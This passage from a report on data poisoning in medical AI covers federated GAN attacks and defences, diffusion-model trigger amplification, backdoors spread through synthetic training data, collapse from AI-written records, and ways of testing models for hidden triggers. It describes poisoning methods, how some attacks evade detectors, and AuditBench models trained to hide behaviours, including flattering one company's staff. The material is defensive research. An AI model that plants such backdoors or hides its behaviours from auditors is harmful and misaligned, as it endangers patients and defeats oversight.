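| FedDetect | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Retraining on 500 clean images per class | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Randomly flipping the images | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Randomly rotating the images | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Averaging based on signs | 0.99 | 0.79 |

FedDetect brought both scores back to the level of an unattacked model. Most of the alternatives did little on the skin lesion photographs, and none did better than no defence on the X-rays. Retraining came close to FedDetect on the skin lesions by this measure, but Jin and Li found that the generated images still didn't match real ones.

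In the 2022 study, Jin and Li also tried using the Wasserstein loss at each hospital, which gives the generator a useful signal even when the discriminator is nearly always right. This lowered the FID under attack from 394 to 110, but the patch appeared in some of the generated images. More stable training seems to have moved the result closer to the ideal case, in which the generator reproduces the poison. Combining the new loss with the server's detection removed the visible patch and lowered the FID to 103. That is better than the unattacked model's 122, but the comparison isn't fair because Jin and Li didn't report an unattacked model with the new loss.

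### An ordinary loss and an unusual hospital

FedDetect looks for a training failure rather than the poison itself, so an attacker might escape it by poisoning fewer images. A rough calculation of the effect assumes that each hospital has the best possible discriminator for its own scans, and that the shared generator draws the patch as often as it appears across all the training images. If the malicious hospital patches every scan, its generator's loss is −0.402, compared with −0.635 at the honest hospitals. If it patches only 10% of its scans, the losses are −0.678 and −0.688. The gap shrinks from 0.233 to 0.010, which the usual fluctuations of GAN training could easily hide. At that rate, the generator would draw the patch on about 2.5% of its images.

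False labels could be even harder to detect. If the malicious hospital labelled some of its malignant lesions "benign", all its images would be genuine, and its discriminator would have no patch to rely on. The generator's loss would probably stay near normal while it learned to produce malignant lesions when benign ones were requested. That would be more dangerous than a ruined generator, because someone not trained to read the images would see nothing wrong with them.

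An attacker who controls the hospital's computers could also report a false loss. Jin and Li assume that trusted hardware or software prevents this. The server's operator could check for poisoning without relying on that assumption, because the server receives each hospital's generator before averaging. The operator could produce a few hundred images from each generator, using the same random inputs and labels, and have a radiologist compare them. The radiologist would need permission to see patients' scans, because generators can reproduce scans from their training data. The study didn't test this check, which would work best for poison that a radiologist can recognise.

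An honest hospital could also be excluded by mistake. Jin and Li assigned images to hospitals at random, so the four hospitals had similar patients. In a real consortium, a children's hospital might have X-rays that look quite different from the rest. Its discriminator could easily tell them from the adult chest X-rays that the shared generator produces, so its loss would stand out even though its data weren't poisoned.

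FedDetect would sharply reduce that hospital's weight, and the published procedure has no step to restore it. Detection runs in about 190 of the 200 rounds, and ten flags, about one every 19 rounds, would leave the hospital with 0.3% of the weight of an unflagged one. The generator would then learn almost nothing from the hospital's patients, and the consortium might not notice that children had disappeared from the synthetic data.

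Using the flag as a reason to investigate would be safer. The consortium could temporarily hold the hospital's weight steady and ask someone there to check a random sample of its scans. It could also record each hospital's usual loss during a trial period and look for sudden changes, although data poisoned from the start would not cause one.

### Robust averaging rules

Other defences ignore the reported loss and make the average harder to distort. Suppose three honest hospitals would change one parameter by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious hospital would change it by 9.0.

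| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds the changes and divides by four | 3.0 |
| Median | Takes the middle value, or the midpoint of the middle two | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 1.05 |
| Krum | Uses the one hospital whose complete update is closest to its neighbours | About 1.0 |
| Sign-based | Reverses the step if too few hospitals agree on its direction | 3.0 |

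The sign-based rule fails here because all four changes are positive. It also had the worst average scores of any defence on both datasets in Jin and Li's tests. One likely reason is that honest hospitals often disagree about the direction of a change because each trains against its own discriminator, so the rule reverses steps that would have been useful.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum handle a single extreme value better, but an attacker can submit 1.2 instead of 9.0. The median and trimmed mean are then still 1.05, slightly above the average of the honest hospitals' values, and small shifts in the same direction can add up over 200 rounds. Krum's mathematical guarantee also requires at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker, so it wouldn't apply to a consortium of four.

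All these rules can discard what an honest hospital has learned. If only one of ten hospitals treats a rare tumour, the other nine will propose almost no change to the parameters that matter most for drawing it. The median change will be close to zero, as it would be if the tumour were an attacker's patch. Hospitals with similar patients therefore have more to gain from robust averaging than hospitals with different specialities.

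This trade-off also matters for language models that hospitals fine-tune through federated learning. An invented trigger phrase appears in only one hospital's notes, so the other hospitals' notes contain no examples that would counteract it. With ten hospitals, plain averaging cuts the malicious change to a tenth of its size in each round, but the attacker can submit it again in the next. Souly and colleagues' experiments with non-federated training suggest that the number of updates containing poison matters more than the poison's share of the data, so averaging may be a weak defence.

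A check like FedDetect would probably be less useful for language models. It works on GANs because the patch disrupts the competition between their two networks, and language models are not trained through such a competition. A language model's loss can fall as smoothly on poisoned notes as on clean ones. If hospitals share only adapters, the server can at least test each one for planted falsehoods before averaging them.

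### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has no discriminator to overfit, so poisoned data is less likely to ruin its training and more likely to show up in the pictures it generates. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* by changing only the training data. They trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, on photographs of ten kinds of object. They added a small patch to 10% of the photographs, none of which showed a garbage truck, and changed their captions to say they showed one.

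The researchers then asked for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck:

| Picture | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the patch | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, with the patch | 19.4% |
| Wrong object, no patch | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, no patch | 26.1% |

The patch appeared in 73.4% of the generated pictures. Poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set, but all of them had the truck caption. If the ten kinds of object were equally common, about half of the training pictures with that caption were poisoned, so the patch became roughly one and a half times as common. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification and found it at every poisoning rate they tried.

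The patch also appeared in generated pictures of trucks, although no picture of a truck in the training set had one. When the researchers poisoned only 1% of the data, most of the additional patches were on pictures that showed the right object. A medical model poisoned this way might generate convincing pneumonia X-rays with an unexplained mark in the corner.

Prompts for other objects produced normal images, with almost the same FID as a clean model's (22.9). A hospital checking a diffusion model should therefore examine a separate sample of images for each diagnosis the model can depict. Amplification makes this easier, because a mark too rare to notice in the training scans may be common in the images generated for one diagnosis.

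Attackers who also control the training can hide a backdoor with less poisoned data. Truong and Le (2026) report in *TooBad* an attack success rate above 85% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, while earlier attacks on the same small photographs typically needed about 10%. Their trigger is in the random noise that the model starts from, and their attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. The result is a reason to be careful with downloaded generators, but it doesn't show that a radiology technician who can only alter 0.5% of a hospital's scans could do the same.

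Defences have improved too. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look at the noise that a diffusion model predicts at each step. In normal use, the prediction changes little from one step to the next, while a trigger in the prompt causes a sudden jump. Their software measures the jump as the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

$$\text{jump}_t = \text{average of } (\hat{\epsilon}_t - \hat{\epsilon}_{t-1})^2$$

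It compares this with the normal range for about 500 clean prompts. The vendor has to share the noise predictions but not the model's weights. Once the software finds the steps where the jumps occur, the vendor can retrain the model on those steps alone. Across five kinds of attack, this retraining disabled an average of 98.5% of triggered samples with a slight loss of image quality.

Wang and colleagues tested general image generators, not medical ones. Their method needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it may not help with poison like Pan and colleagues', which affects ordinary captions. Truong and Le report that their attack evaded the existing defences they tested, so a clean result from one detector shouldn't be taken as proof that there is no poison.

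### Making poisoned scans look real

An attacker can use a GAN to produce poisoned images that experts accept as real. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added tumours to some lung CT scans and removed them from others. Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre, and has a GAN fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one GAN on large nodules to add what looks like cancer, and another on tiny harmless nodules to remove signs of it. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics processor, using free public scans.

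Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the software had removed tumours. After learning about the attack, they read another 20 scans. Added tumours still misled them in 60% to 70% of cases and removals in about 90%, though this trial had only five scans of each kind.

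A simpler method, automatically pasting real tumours into healthy scans, was much less convincing. One of the radiologists identified all ten scans made this way as fakes because the edges and texture didn't match.

More recent results with flat X-rays are a little more encouraging. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists examined a set of images, half of them real and half AI-generated. Before the researchers mentioned fakes, only 41% of the radiologists noticed the ones made by ChatGPT. Once they knew, they could tell real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy on chest X-rays from RoentGen, a medical diffusion model, ranged from 62% to 78%. Radiologists with more years of experience were no more accurate.

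Neither study trained a model on the fake scans, so they don't show how well such scans would work as poison. Having a radiologist reread a sample of the training scans is a good check for false labels, but both studies show that it may miss false images. If an insider added tumours to healthy women's scans and labelled them "cancer", the labels would match what the radiologist saw, and the scans would pass. The biopsy results wouldn't match the labels, so it makes sense to take cancer labels from pathology reports where they exist.

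The best protection against altered scans is a digital signature that the scanner adds when it takes the image. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive that used them. A hospital that adopts signatures should check them before it crops or resizes the scans for training, and keep the signed originals. Signatures do not prevent someone from attaching a false label to a signed scan.

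## Training on synthetic patient data

Scanners can digitally sign the images they take, but synthetic images don't come from a scanner, so anyone who trains a model on them has to trust the generator instead.

Developers use synthetic data where real data are scarce or private. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes adding generated X-rays to real training sets that are too small or have too few examples of some conditions. *RoentMod* (2025) reports making 160,000 modified chest X-rays from 10,000 generated ones. A review, *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, reports that generated images can substantially improve diagnostic classifiers, and that a large enough set sometimes helps as much as real data.

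### How a backdoor passes from one model to the next

A hospital might download a generator of skin-lesion photographs to help train a classifier. Suppose an attacker has trained the generator on photographs in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, has a faint pattern over it. The generator learns the pattern as part of what "benign" looks like and includes it whenever the hospital requests a benign lesion. A classifier trained on these images learns that the pattern means "benign". If someone later adds the pattern to a photograph of a melanoma, the classifier may call it benign.

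This is clean-label poisoning, so a dermatologist who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. The attack works without the hospital typing a trigger, but the attacker needs access first to the generator and later to a patient's photograph.

The poisoned share of the classifier's training set is

$$\text{poisoned share} = s \times c \times m$$

where *s* is the synthetic share of the training set, *c* is the target class's share of the synthetic images, and *m* is the share of those images that contain the trigger.

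In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained diffusion models from scratch, with a trigger on the images of one class, and then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and synthetic images. If every synthetic image in the target class has the trigger, 5% of the classifier's training images are poisoned, because half the images are synthetic and a tenth of those are in the target class. The table gives attack success rates for four published triggers.

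| Trigger | Added directly to the classifier's data | Through a generator, all target-class images poisoned | Through a generator, half of them poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (simple) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC (simple) | 67.3% | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus (finely detailed) | 98.8% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT (finely detailed) | 97.7% | 75.0% | 63.5% |

Lu and colleagues' abstract calls the attack about as effective as conventional poisoning. This was true of the two simple triggers when all the target-class images were poisoned, but the detailed triggers were more than 20 points less effective after the generator reproduced them. Poisoning only half the images weakened the attack further, because the generator then drew the trigger less consistently.

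Ordinary tests would not have raised suspicion. The backdoored classifiers labeled about 94.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained on real images alone, and the generators' image quality hardly changed.

The attack also worked when there were very few real images, which is when a hospital would most want synthetic ones. In one test with five real and 800 synthetic images per class, the synthetic images raised accuracy on clean images by more than 10 points, and the backdoor still worked.

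### Why a pretrained generator resisted

Training a high-resolution generator from scratch can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, so most users fine-tune an existing one. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images with the COMBAT trigger, the attack success rate in the classifier was only 2.5%. They give three reasons:

- Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge number of images what ordinary objects look like, and a short period of fine-tuning did little to add a fine new pattern.
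- It works on a compressed version of each image, and compression blurs or removes details as small as a few pixels.
- It makes pictures by removing noise, and a faint trigger looks much like noise.

The attempt also degraded the generator. Its FID was 79, compared with 23 after clean fine-tuning, so a user would probably have noticed. Lu and colleagues then improved the attack, raising its success rate to 46.5% for a modified version of this trigger.

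A pretrained generator can still be poisoned during fine-tuning. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports attack success rates of 74% to 100% after Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on data that was 5% poisoned. The attack made the generator produce a chosen image and did not involve a classifier, but it shows that fine-tuning can plant a backdoor that isn't a faint pattern.

### A generator that marks only some images

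In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026), the generator adds a small magenta square to some of the images in one class. The researchers trained classifiers entirely on generated images, using CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets. In one version of the attack, the marked images are correctly labelled. In a mislabelled version, the generator sometimes produces a marked image of something other than the requested class.

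Diffusion models can generate images by a slow method or a faster one with fewer steps, and the choice affected the attack success rate.

| Images | No backdoor | Correctly labelled: slow / fast | Mislabelled: slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11–12% | 96.5% / 49.2% | 95.0% / 69.4% |
| German traffic signs | 3–4% | 28.4% / 17.6% | 98.5% / 79.0% |
| US and Canadian traffic signs | 1–2% | 64.4% / 28.6% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

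The correctly labelled attack, which is harder to detect, was much weaker on traffic signs. Aiken and colleagues also tried to make classifiers misread only one chosen class. The slow method succeeded 90.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the square also changed the answers for other classes, so the attack was less selective than they intended.

The CIFAR-10 result required little poison. With the slow method, the generator put the square on about 8.8% of the images in the target class. That is roughly 440 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.9%, compared with 5% in Lu and colleagues' main experiment. But the square was bright and covered a sixteenth of each picture, so it was easy for a classifier to learn and would be easy for a person to see.

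### What is known about medical images

Neither study used medical images, and no published replication seems to have done so. Researchers have tested parts of the process separately. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, showed that a chest X-ray classifier can learn a 3 × 3 pixel trigger from poisoned training images. Jin and Li showed that images from an attacked medical GAN can make a classifier less accurate, but their attack ruined the images and did not pass on a hidden trigger.

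The outcome of a full test of the attack on medical images is hard to predict. Many medical classifiers distinguish only two classes, such as pneumonia and normal. If the classes were equally common, half the training images were synthetic, and every synthetic image in the target class were poisoned, 25% of the training set would be poisoned, which should help the attacker. But a generator fine-tuned on a few thousand scans may reproduce faint details badly, as Stable Diffusion did at first.

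### Poison in synthetic text

Poison seems to spread less easily through synthetic text. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then had it answer ordinary questions to produce training data for another model. Many of the attacks worked almost every time when tested directly, but at most 1.1% of the synthetic answers contained poison, and usually far fewer did, because at most 0.24% of the questions in the public collections they examined touched on the poisoned subjects. The researchers then designed an attack that spreads to answers on unrelated subjects, and in one test it poisoned 88% of them.

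A hospital may get less protection from this than a general developer, because its questions are more specialised. If a hospital asks a model for 5,000 synthetic oncology notes and 300 of them involve a drug about which the model has learned something false, all 300 could repeat the falsehood. Synthetic text can also pass on a behaviour that no reader would notice, as in the earlier experiment where lists of numbers led a model to answer in German.

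### When AI-written notes become training data

Hospitals also produce synthetic data unintentionally. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI in clinical work in 2024. AI-written notes stay in patients' records, and developers may later train new models on those records. False histories from the scripted patients described earlier could enter models this way, but training on AI-written notes can do damage even without an attacker.

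He and colleagues simulated an extreme version. They fine-tuned a model on real data and had it generate a new dataset. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that dataset alone, and repeated the process for four rounds. Because each round started from the original model, any decline came from the data and not from extra training.

With 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary of the generated text shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. In a smaller set of general clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

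Another model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. By the last round, the share of its reports that were unique had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%, even though the X-rays were all real. The share that gave false reassurance about a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The paper's figures for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) are inconsistent. Detection fell from 82% to 30% by one measure but rose from 34.2% to 95.2% by another. The second measure may have counted reports containing "no pneumothorax". The overall decline is too large to doubt, but the exact percentages are less certain.

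Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They had to change 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, and about 88% of the text from the last two rounds. The model was poor even when trained on real summaries, so a better one might decline more slowly.

Images also deteriorated over four rounds, with FID rising from 22.9 to 115.9 and the share of generated X-rays that appeared to show men rising from 53% to 70%. He and colleagues also trained one diagnostic classifier on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones. The classifier trained on synthetic X-rays had a lower AUC for most conditions, by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for fractures. They tested on only 500 real X-rays, which probably included few fractures, so the difference for fractures may be partly due to chance. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000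 real ones brought no consistent benefit, unlike in Jin and Li's experiment with skin lesions.

Keeping some real data in every round helped a great deal. The table shows perplexity and age error after four rounds. Perplexity was about 5.4 before the loop began. Age error is the gap between the apparent ages in generated X-rays and those of real patients.

| Real share of the training data | Perplexity on real reports | Age error (years) |
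|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.3 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 |

The first 25% of real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity but did not improve the ages. He et al. suggest keeping at least 50% to 75% real data. They also report that generating more synthetic reports raised perplexity to 346.6, but the comparison with the 211.5 in the table is weak because that figure has a spread of ±209.

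Real hospitals don't discard all their human-written notes every time they train a model, and clinicians correct some of what AI writes. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual than in their experiment, which shows what happens without safeguards and doesn't measure how fast today's records are deteriorating.

### Telling an accident from an attack

| | Accidental degradation | Backdoor from a generator |
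|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model | Loses rare findings and variety | Gives the attacker's answer when it sees a trigger |
| Tests on real patients' data | Results get worse | Results look normal |
| Effect of adding real data | Slows the decline | An equal mix didn't stop it |

If a model stops reporting rare findings, the cause is more likely to be repeated training on synthetic data than an attack, particularly if it misses many different ones. If it misses only one finding, or misses findings only in one group of patients, somebody should check where the training examples for that finding came from. The same degradation might also remove some poison, since a planted claim about a rare drug could disappear along with the accurate ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

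### Choices for a user of synthetic data

The origin of the generator matters most. The safest generator is one that the hospital trained on scans it had checked, starting from a base model it got directly from the developer. For each synthetic image or note, the hospital should record the date, the generator and the generator's hash. He et al. similarly recommend permanent tags on AI-written text in patients' records.

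An image's origin is hard to work out later from the image alone. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, built a detector that flagged 4,677 of 5,000 synthetic chest X-rays as synthetic, although it had never trained on images from the generator that made them. It wrongly flagged only 110 of 2,297 real X-rays from the collection used to set its threshold. But it also flagged 568 of 957 real X-rays (59.4%) from a different collection. A hospital that relied on this detector could discard most of a partner's genuine scans.

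Keeping a fixed share of real data in the training set protects well against degradation but poorly against a backdoor. Even if 75% of a training set with two equal classes is real, a generator that marks every image it produces for one class poisons 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the whole set. That is more than twice the poisoned share in Lu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment.

Someone should also compare the synthetic images in each class with real ones. If 8.8% of the images in one class have a visible mark, as in Aiken and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, looking at 33 images from that class gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one marked image. A random sample from all ten classes would need about 340 images for the same chance.

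Averaging may reveal a pattern too faint to see in a single image. If the brightness of a pixel varies between images with a standard deviation σ, the difference between the average of *N* synthetic images and the average of *N* real ones varies by only

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$$

If pixel brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the difference between the averages of 400 real and 400 synthetic images has a standard error of about 3.5 levels at each pixel. A pattern that adds 10 levels in the same place on every synthetic image should therefore stand out. The generator's harmless artifacts will also appear, but they are likely to be in every class, while a trigger is in only one. This method wouldn't work for a pattern that changes position or appears on few images.

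Software can make a similar comparison. *AI alignment in medical imaging* trained a classifier to distinguish 2,500 real images from 2,500 synthetic ones, separately for different racial groups. It used only healthy patients so that disease wouldn't affect the result. A hospital could do the same for each diagnosis. If synthetic images are much easier to recognise for one diagnosis than for the others, a radiologist should find out why.

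Finally, the hospital should train a test classifier on real data alone. This classifier can check the labels on the synthetic images, which should expose many of the wrong labels in a mislabelling attack like Aiken and colleagues'. The hospital can also compare it with the classifier trained on both real and synthetic data, testing each on real scans from patients whose data were not used to train either classifier or the generator. If the classifier trained on both does worse on a rare condition, the synthetic data are probably degrading it.

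This comparison won't detect a backdoor unless the scans contain the trigger. If averaging has revealed a suspicious pattern in one class, the hospital can add it to real scans from the other classes. If only the classifier trained on the mixture changes its answers, the hospital should stop using the generator and retrain without its images.

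## Testing a finished model for poisoning

A hospital can test a model even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained. Developers usually test medical language models on exam questions, but a good score is very weak evidence that a model was not poisoned.

### Why exam scores miss poison

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, even though harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts meant to provoke them. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 poisoned models with the originals on three general benchmarks. The scores differed by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4, and the poisoned model scored slightly higher in 16 of the 36 comparisons. The GPT-4o version that Yang, Jin and colleagues poisoned to order unnecessary tests scored higher than its clean counterpart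 on all three medical exams.

Benchmarks cover many subjects thinly, while a planted falsehood may affect only one. Suppose poison raises the rate of harmful answers about one drug from 5% to 12%, and a 1,000-question benchmark has five questions on that drug. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of extra wrong answers is

$$5 \times (0.12 - 0.05) = 0.35$$

That is about a third of a question, or 0.035 percentage points. Chance alone moves a score of about 91% by 0.9 points, roughly 25 times as much. If the model has a backdoor, the benchmark almost certainly doesn't contain its trigger.

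Multiple-choice questions can also miss poisoning, because a model that has learned a false reason to avoid a vaccine can't give that reason if it isn't among the options. Similarly, FID, which is used to test image generators, can hide a fault in the images for one diagnosis because it is calculated over all the images together.

### How many questions one topic needs

To detect the change in the example, the tester has to ask about the drug itself. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates of harmful answers in the clean and poisoned models, the number of questions to put to each model is about

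$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5% and 12%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1531}{0.0049} \approx 245$$

A general benchmark with the same mix of subjects would need about 10 million questions to do as well. The number also depends heavily on the size of the change:

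| Harmful answers, clean model | Harmful answers, poisoned model | Questions for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% | 12% | 245 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 5% | 50% | about 12 |

The formula assumes 245 separate questions. Suppose the tester instead writes 49 questions, each in five wordings. If answers to different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 245 answers carry only as much information as 82 independent ones. Giving both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, since a hard question tends to be hard for both.

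Testing many topics produces false alarms. With 50 topics, a clean model would fail on two or three by chance. The tester can retest those topics with new questions, but a poisoned topic then has to fail both tests to be detected. The chance of that is only 64% with 245 questions in each test, or about 78% if the second test uses 500.

### Choosing topics and wordings

If a model's training data has been poisoned about one drug out of 2,000, a hospital that tests the model on 50 drugs chosen at random has a 2.5% chance of including that drug. The hospital can do much better by choosing topics according to potential harm and likely motive. Insulin doses, blood thinners, opioids and drugs in pregnancy belong on the list because a wrong answer could kill someone. Rare diseases and newly approved drugs belong there because a few planted documents can outweigh the accurate ones. Products whose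 makers would gain from a biased recommendation also belong on the list. These tests can find planted falsehoods only on the topics they cover.

Open questions let the model produce false claims that the tester didn't mention. The tester should word each question in several ways, for instance as a worried patient would ask it, as a doctor using abbreviations would, and as a request for a full treatment plan, because a single wording might not bring out the false claim.

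Yang, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the prompts for their poisoned models, which lowered the attack success rate by an average of 42.7% in GPT-4o and 16.9% in Llama 3.3. An answer that changes when only the wording has changed is worth investigating. But consistent answers don't show that a model is clean. When the researchers trained the models on reworded prompts, rewording the test prompts lowered GPT-4o's rate by only 10.5% and didn't lower Llama's at all.

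### Matched pairs of patients

A tester can check whether a model treats one kind of patient differently by writing two versions of a case that differ in a single detail. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 clinical vignettes this way, varying gender, race, age and other characteristics. In a study separate from their work on medical misinformation, Omar and colleagues used 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for others.

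Pairing also makes a test more sensitive. Suppose 200 cases are each written once for a man and once for a woman, and the model gives harmful advice in 20 of the men's versions and 36 of the women's. If the versions are treated as two unrelated groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 50 tests. But suppose the pairs show that 16 cases went wrong in both versions, 4 only for the man and 20 only for the woman. If the patient's sex made no difference, the 24 cases that went wrong in only one version should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen only about once in 650 tests.

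Matched pairs can reveal ordinary bias, and they can reveal a backdoor if the tester happens to vary the feature that triggers it. Besides demographics, testers should vary insurance, the name of the clinic, the patient's current drugs, the language of the note, and common symptom words, which Afane and colleagues used as triggers. An attacker who chooses a common word risks detection because realistic tests will contain it. If the word is in one note out of ten, a set of 245 real notes will have about 25 examples.

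A tester can check each feature individually but probably only the most plausible combinations, because twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

### What to compare the answers with

A tester needs to compare a suspect model with more than one other model. Yang, Jin and colleagues asked several models, before any fine-tuning, whether patients should get a Covid vaccine. GPT-4 recommended it for every patient and Llama 2 70B for 8% of them. Nobody had poisoned either model for the experiment, but a tester who compared only those two could easily have suspected one of being poisoned.

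Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model can also mislead. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on normal answers raised the share of patients for whom it recommended the vaccine by 79 percentage points, to 87%. This harmless training changed the model's advice far more than the poison did in the invented example.

The best model to compare against is the same base model fine-tuned on similar data that the hospital trusts. This comparison won't reveal poison in the base model, so the tester also needs two or three models from other developers. These may have learned the same falsehood if it was on a widely copied web page, so it helps to include one whose training data ends before the suspected poisoning could have begun.

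Clinicians should write down what counts as a harmful answer before they see any, then grade the answers from all the models in random order without knowing which model produced each one. A clinician who knows which model is under suspicion may grade it more harshly.

Graders may also overlook some harmful answers. If they miss a fifth of them, the measured rates in the example fall to 4% and 9.6%, and the test needs about 313 questions per model. Testers can estimate how many the graders miss by including some answers with known errors without telling them.

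Testing 50 topics on two models produces 24,500 answers, which take about 200 hours to grade at 30 seconds each. Software can check simple things, such as whether an answer recommends a given drug, so that clinicians grade only the answers that need judgement. GPT-4 did so badly at recognising poisoned advice that a language model shouldn't do all the grading.

### Triggers that nobody guesses

Testing a model's answers will reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger or something close to it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 22,000 years to try them all. Sampling realistic cases at random doesn't solve the problem either. If one real consultation in 10,000 contains the trigger, the tester needs about 30,000 consultations for a 95% chance of including even one, and someone must then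 notice the single bad answer.

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest to find triggers in language models. Entrants knew that each model had a backdoor, whereas a hospital wouldn't know whether its model had one. According to one entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the backdoor in a warm-up model, three fully solved one of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another entrant reports making progress only after switching from prompting the models to inspecting their weights.

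Many triggers work even when incomplete, which gives testers an advantage. The warm-up model in the contest often responded to general mentions of its trigger's subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger, and in their smallest model a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial or approximate triggers.

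### Tests that look for hidden behaviour

Several methods try to make a model produce clues that it was poisoned. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, gave a model an ordinary prompt and used each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The idea is that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data, which includes the trigger. They tested six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts on each.

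The loops exposed a backdoor in five of the six models, while repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. A single loop succeeded 19.2% of the time. Twenty loops would expose almost 99% of backdoored models if each loop had that chance independently, but no loop exposed the backdoor in the sixth model, so some backdoors may go undetected however many loops a tester runs. The backdoors also produced obviously malicious text, which is much easier to recognise than a subtly wrong dose.

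Detectors often do worse when other researchers try them. Hasan and Hossain describe two from 2025 that scored well in their developers' tests. BAIT looks for a fixed response that the model completes unusually easily, and had an AUC of 0.98 across 153 models. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a second backdoor from examples in the prompt, and scored close to 1. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own backdoored models, BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and ICLScan found between 0% and 67%. ICLScan also requires the tester to know what the backdoor does.

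In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied how to find hidden behaviours more generally. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success averaged only 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had been trained on examples of the behaviour and then penalised for confessing. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better.

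One of those behaviours resembled a backdoor triggered by a patient feature. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked for that company, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A hospital could try having a model write patients' questions and checking whether a drug or type of patient comes up unusually often.

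### Attackers who know the test

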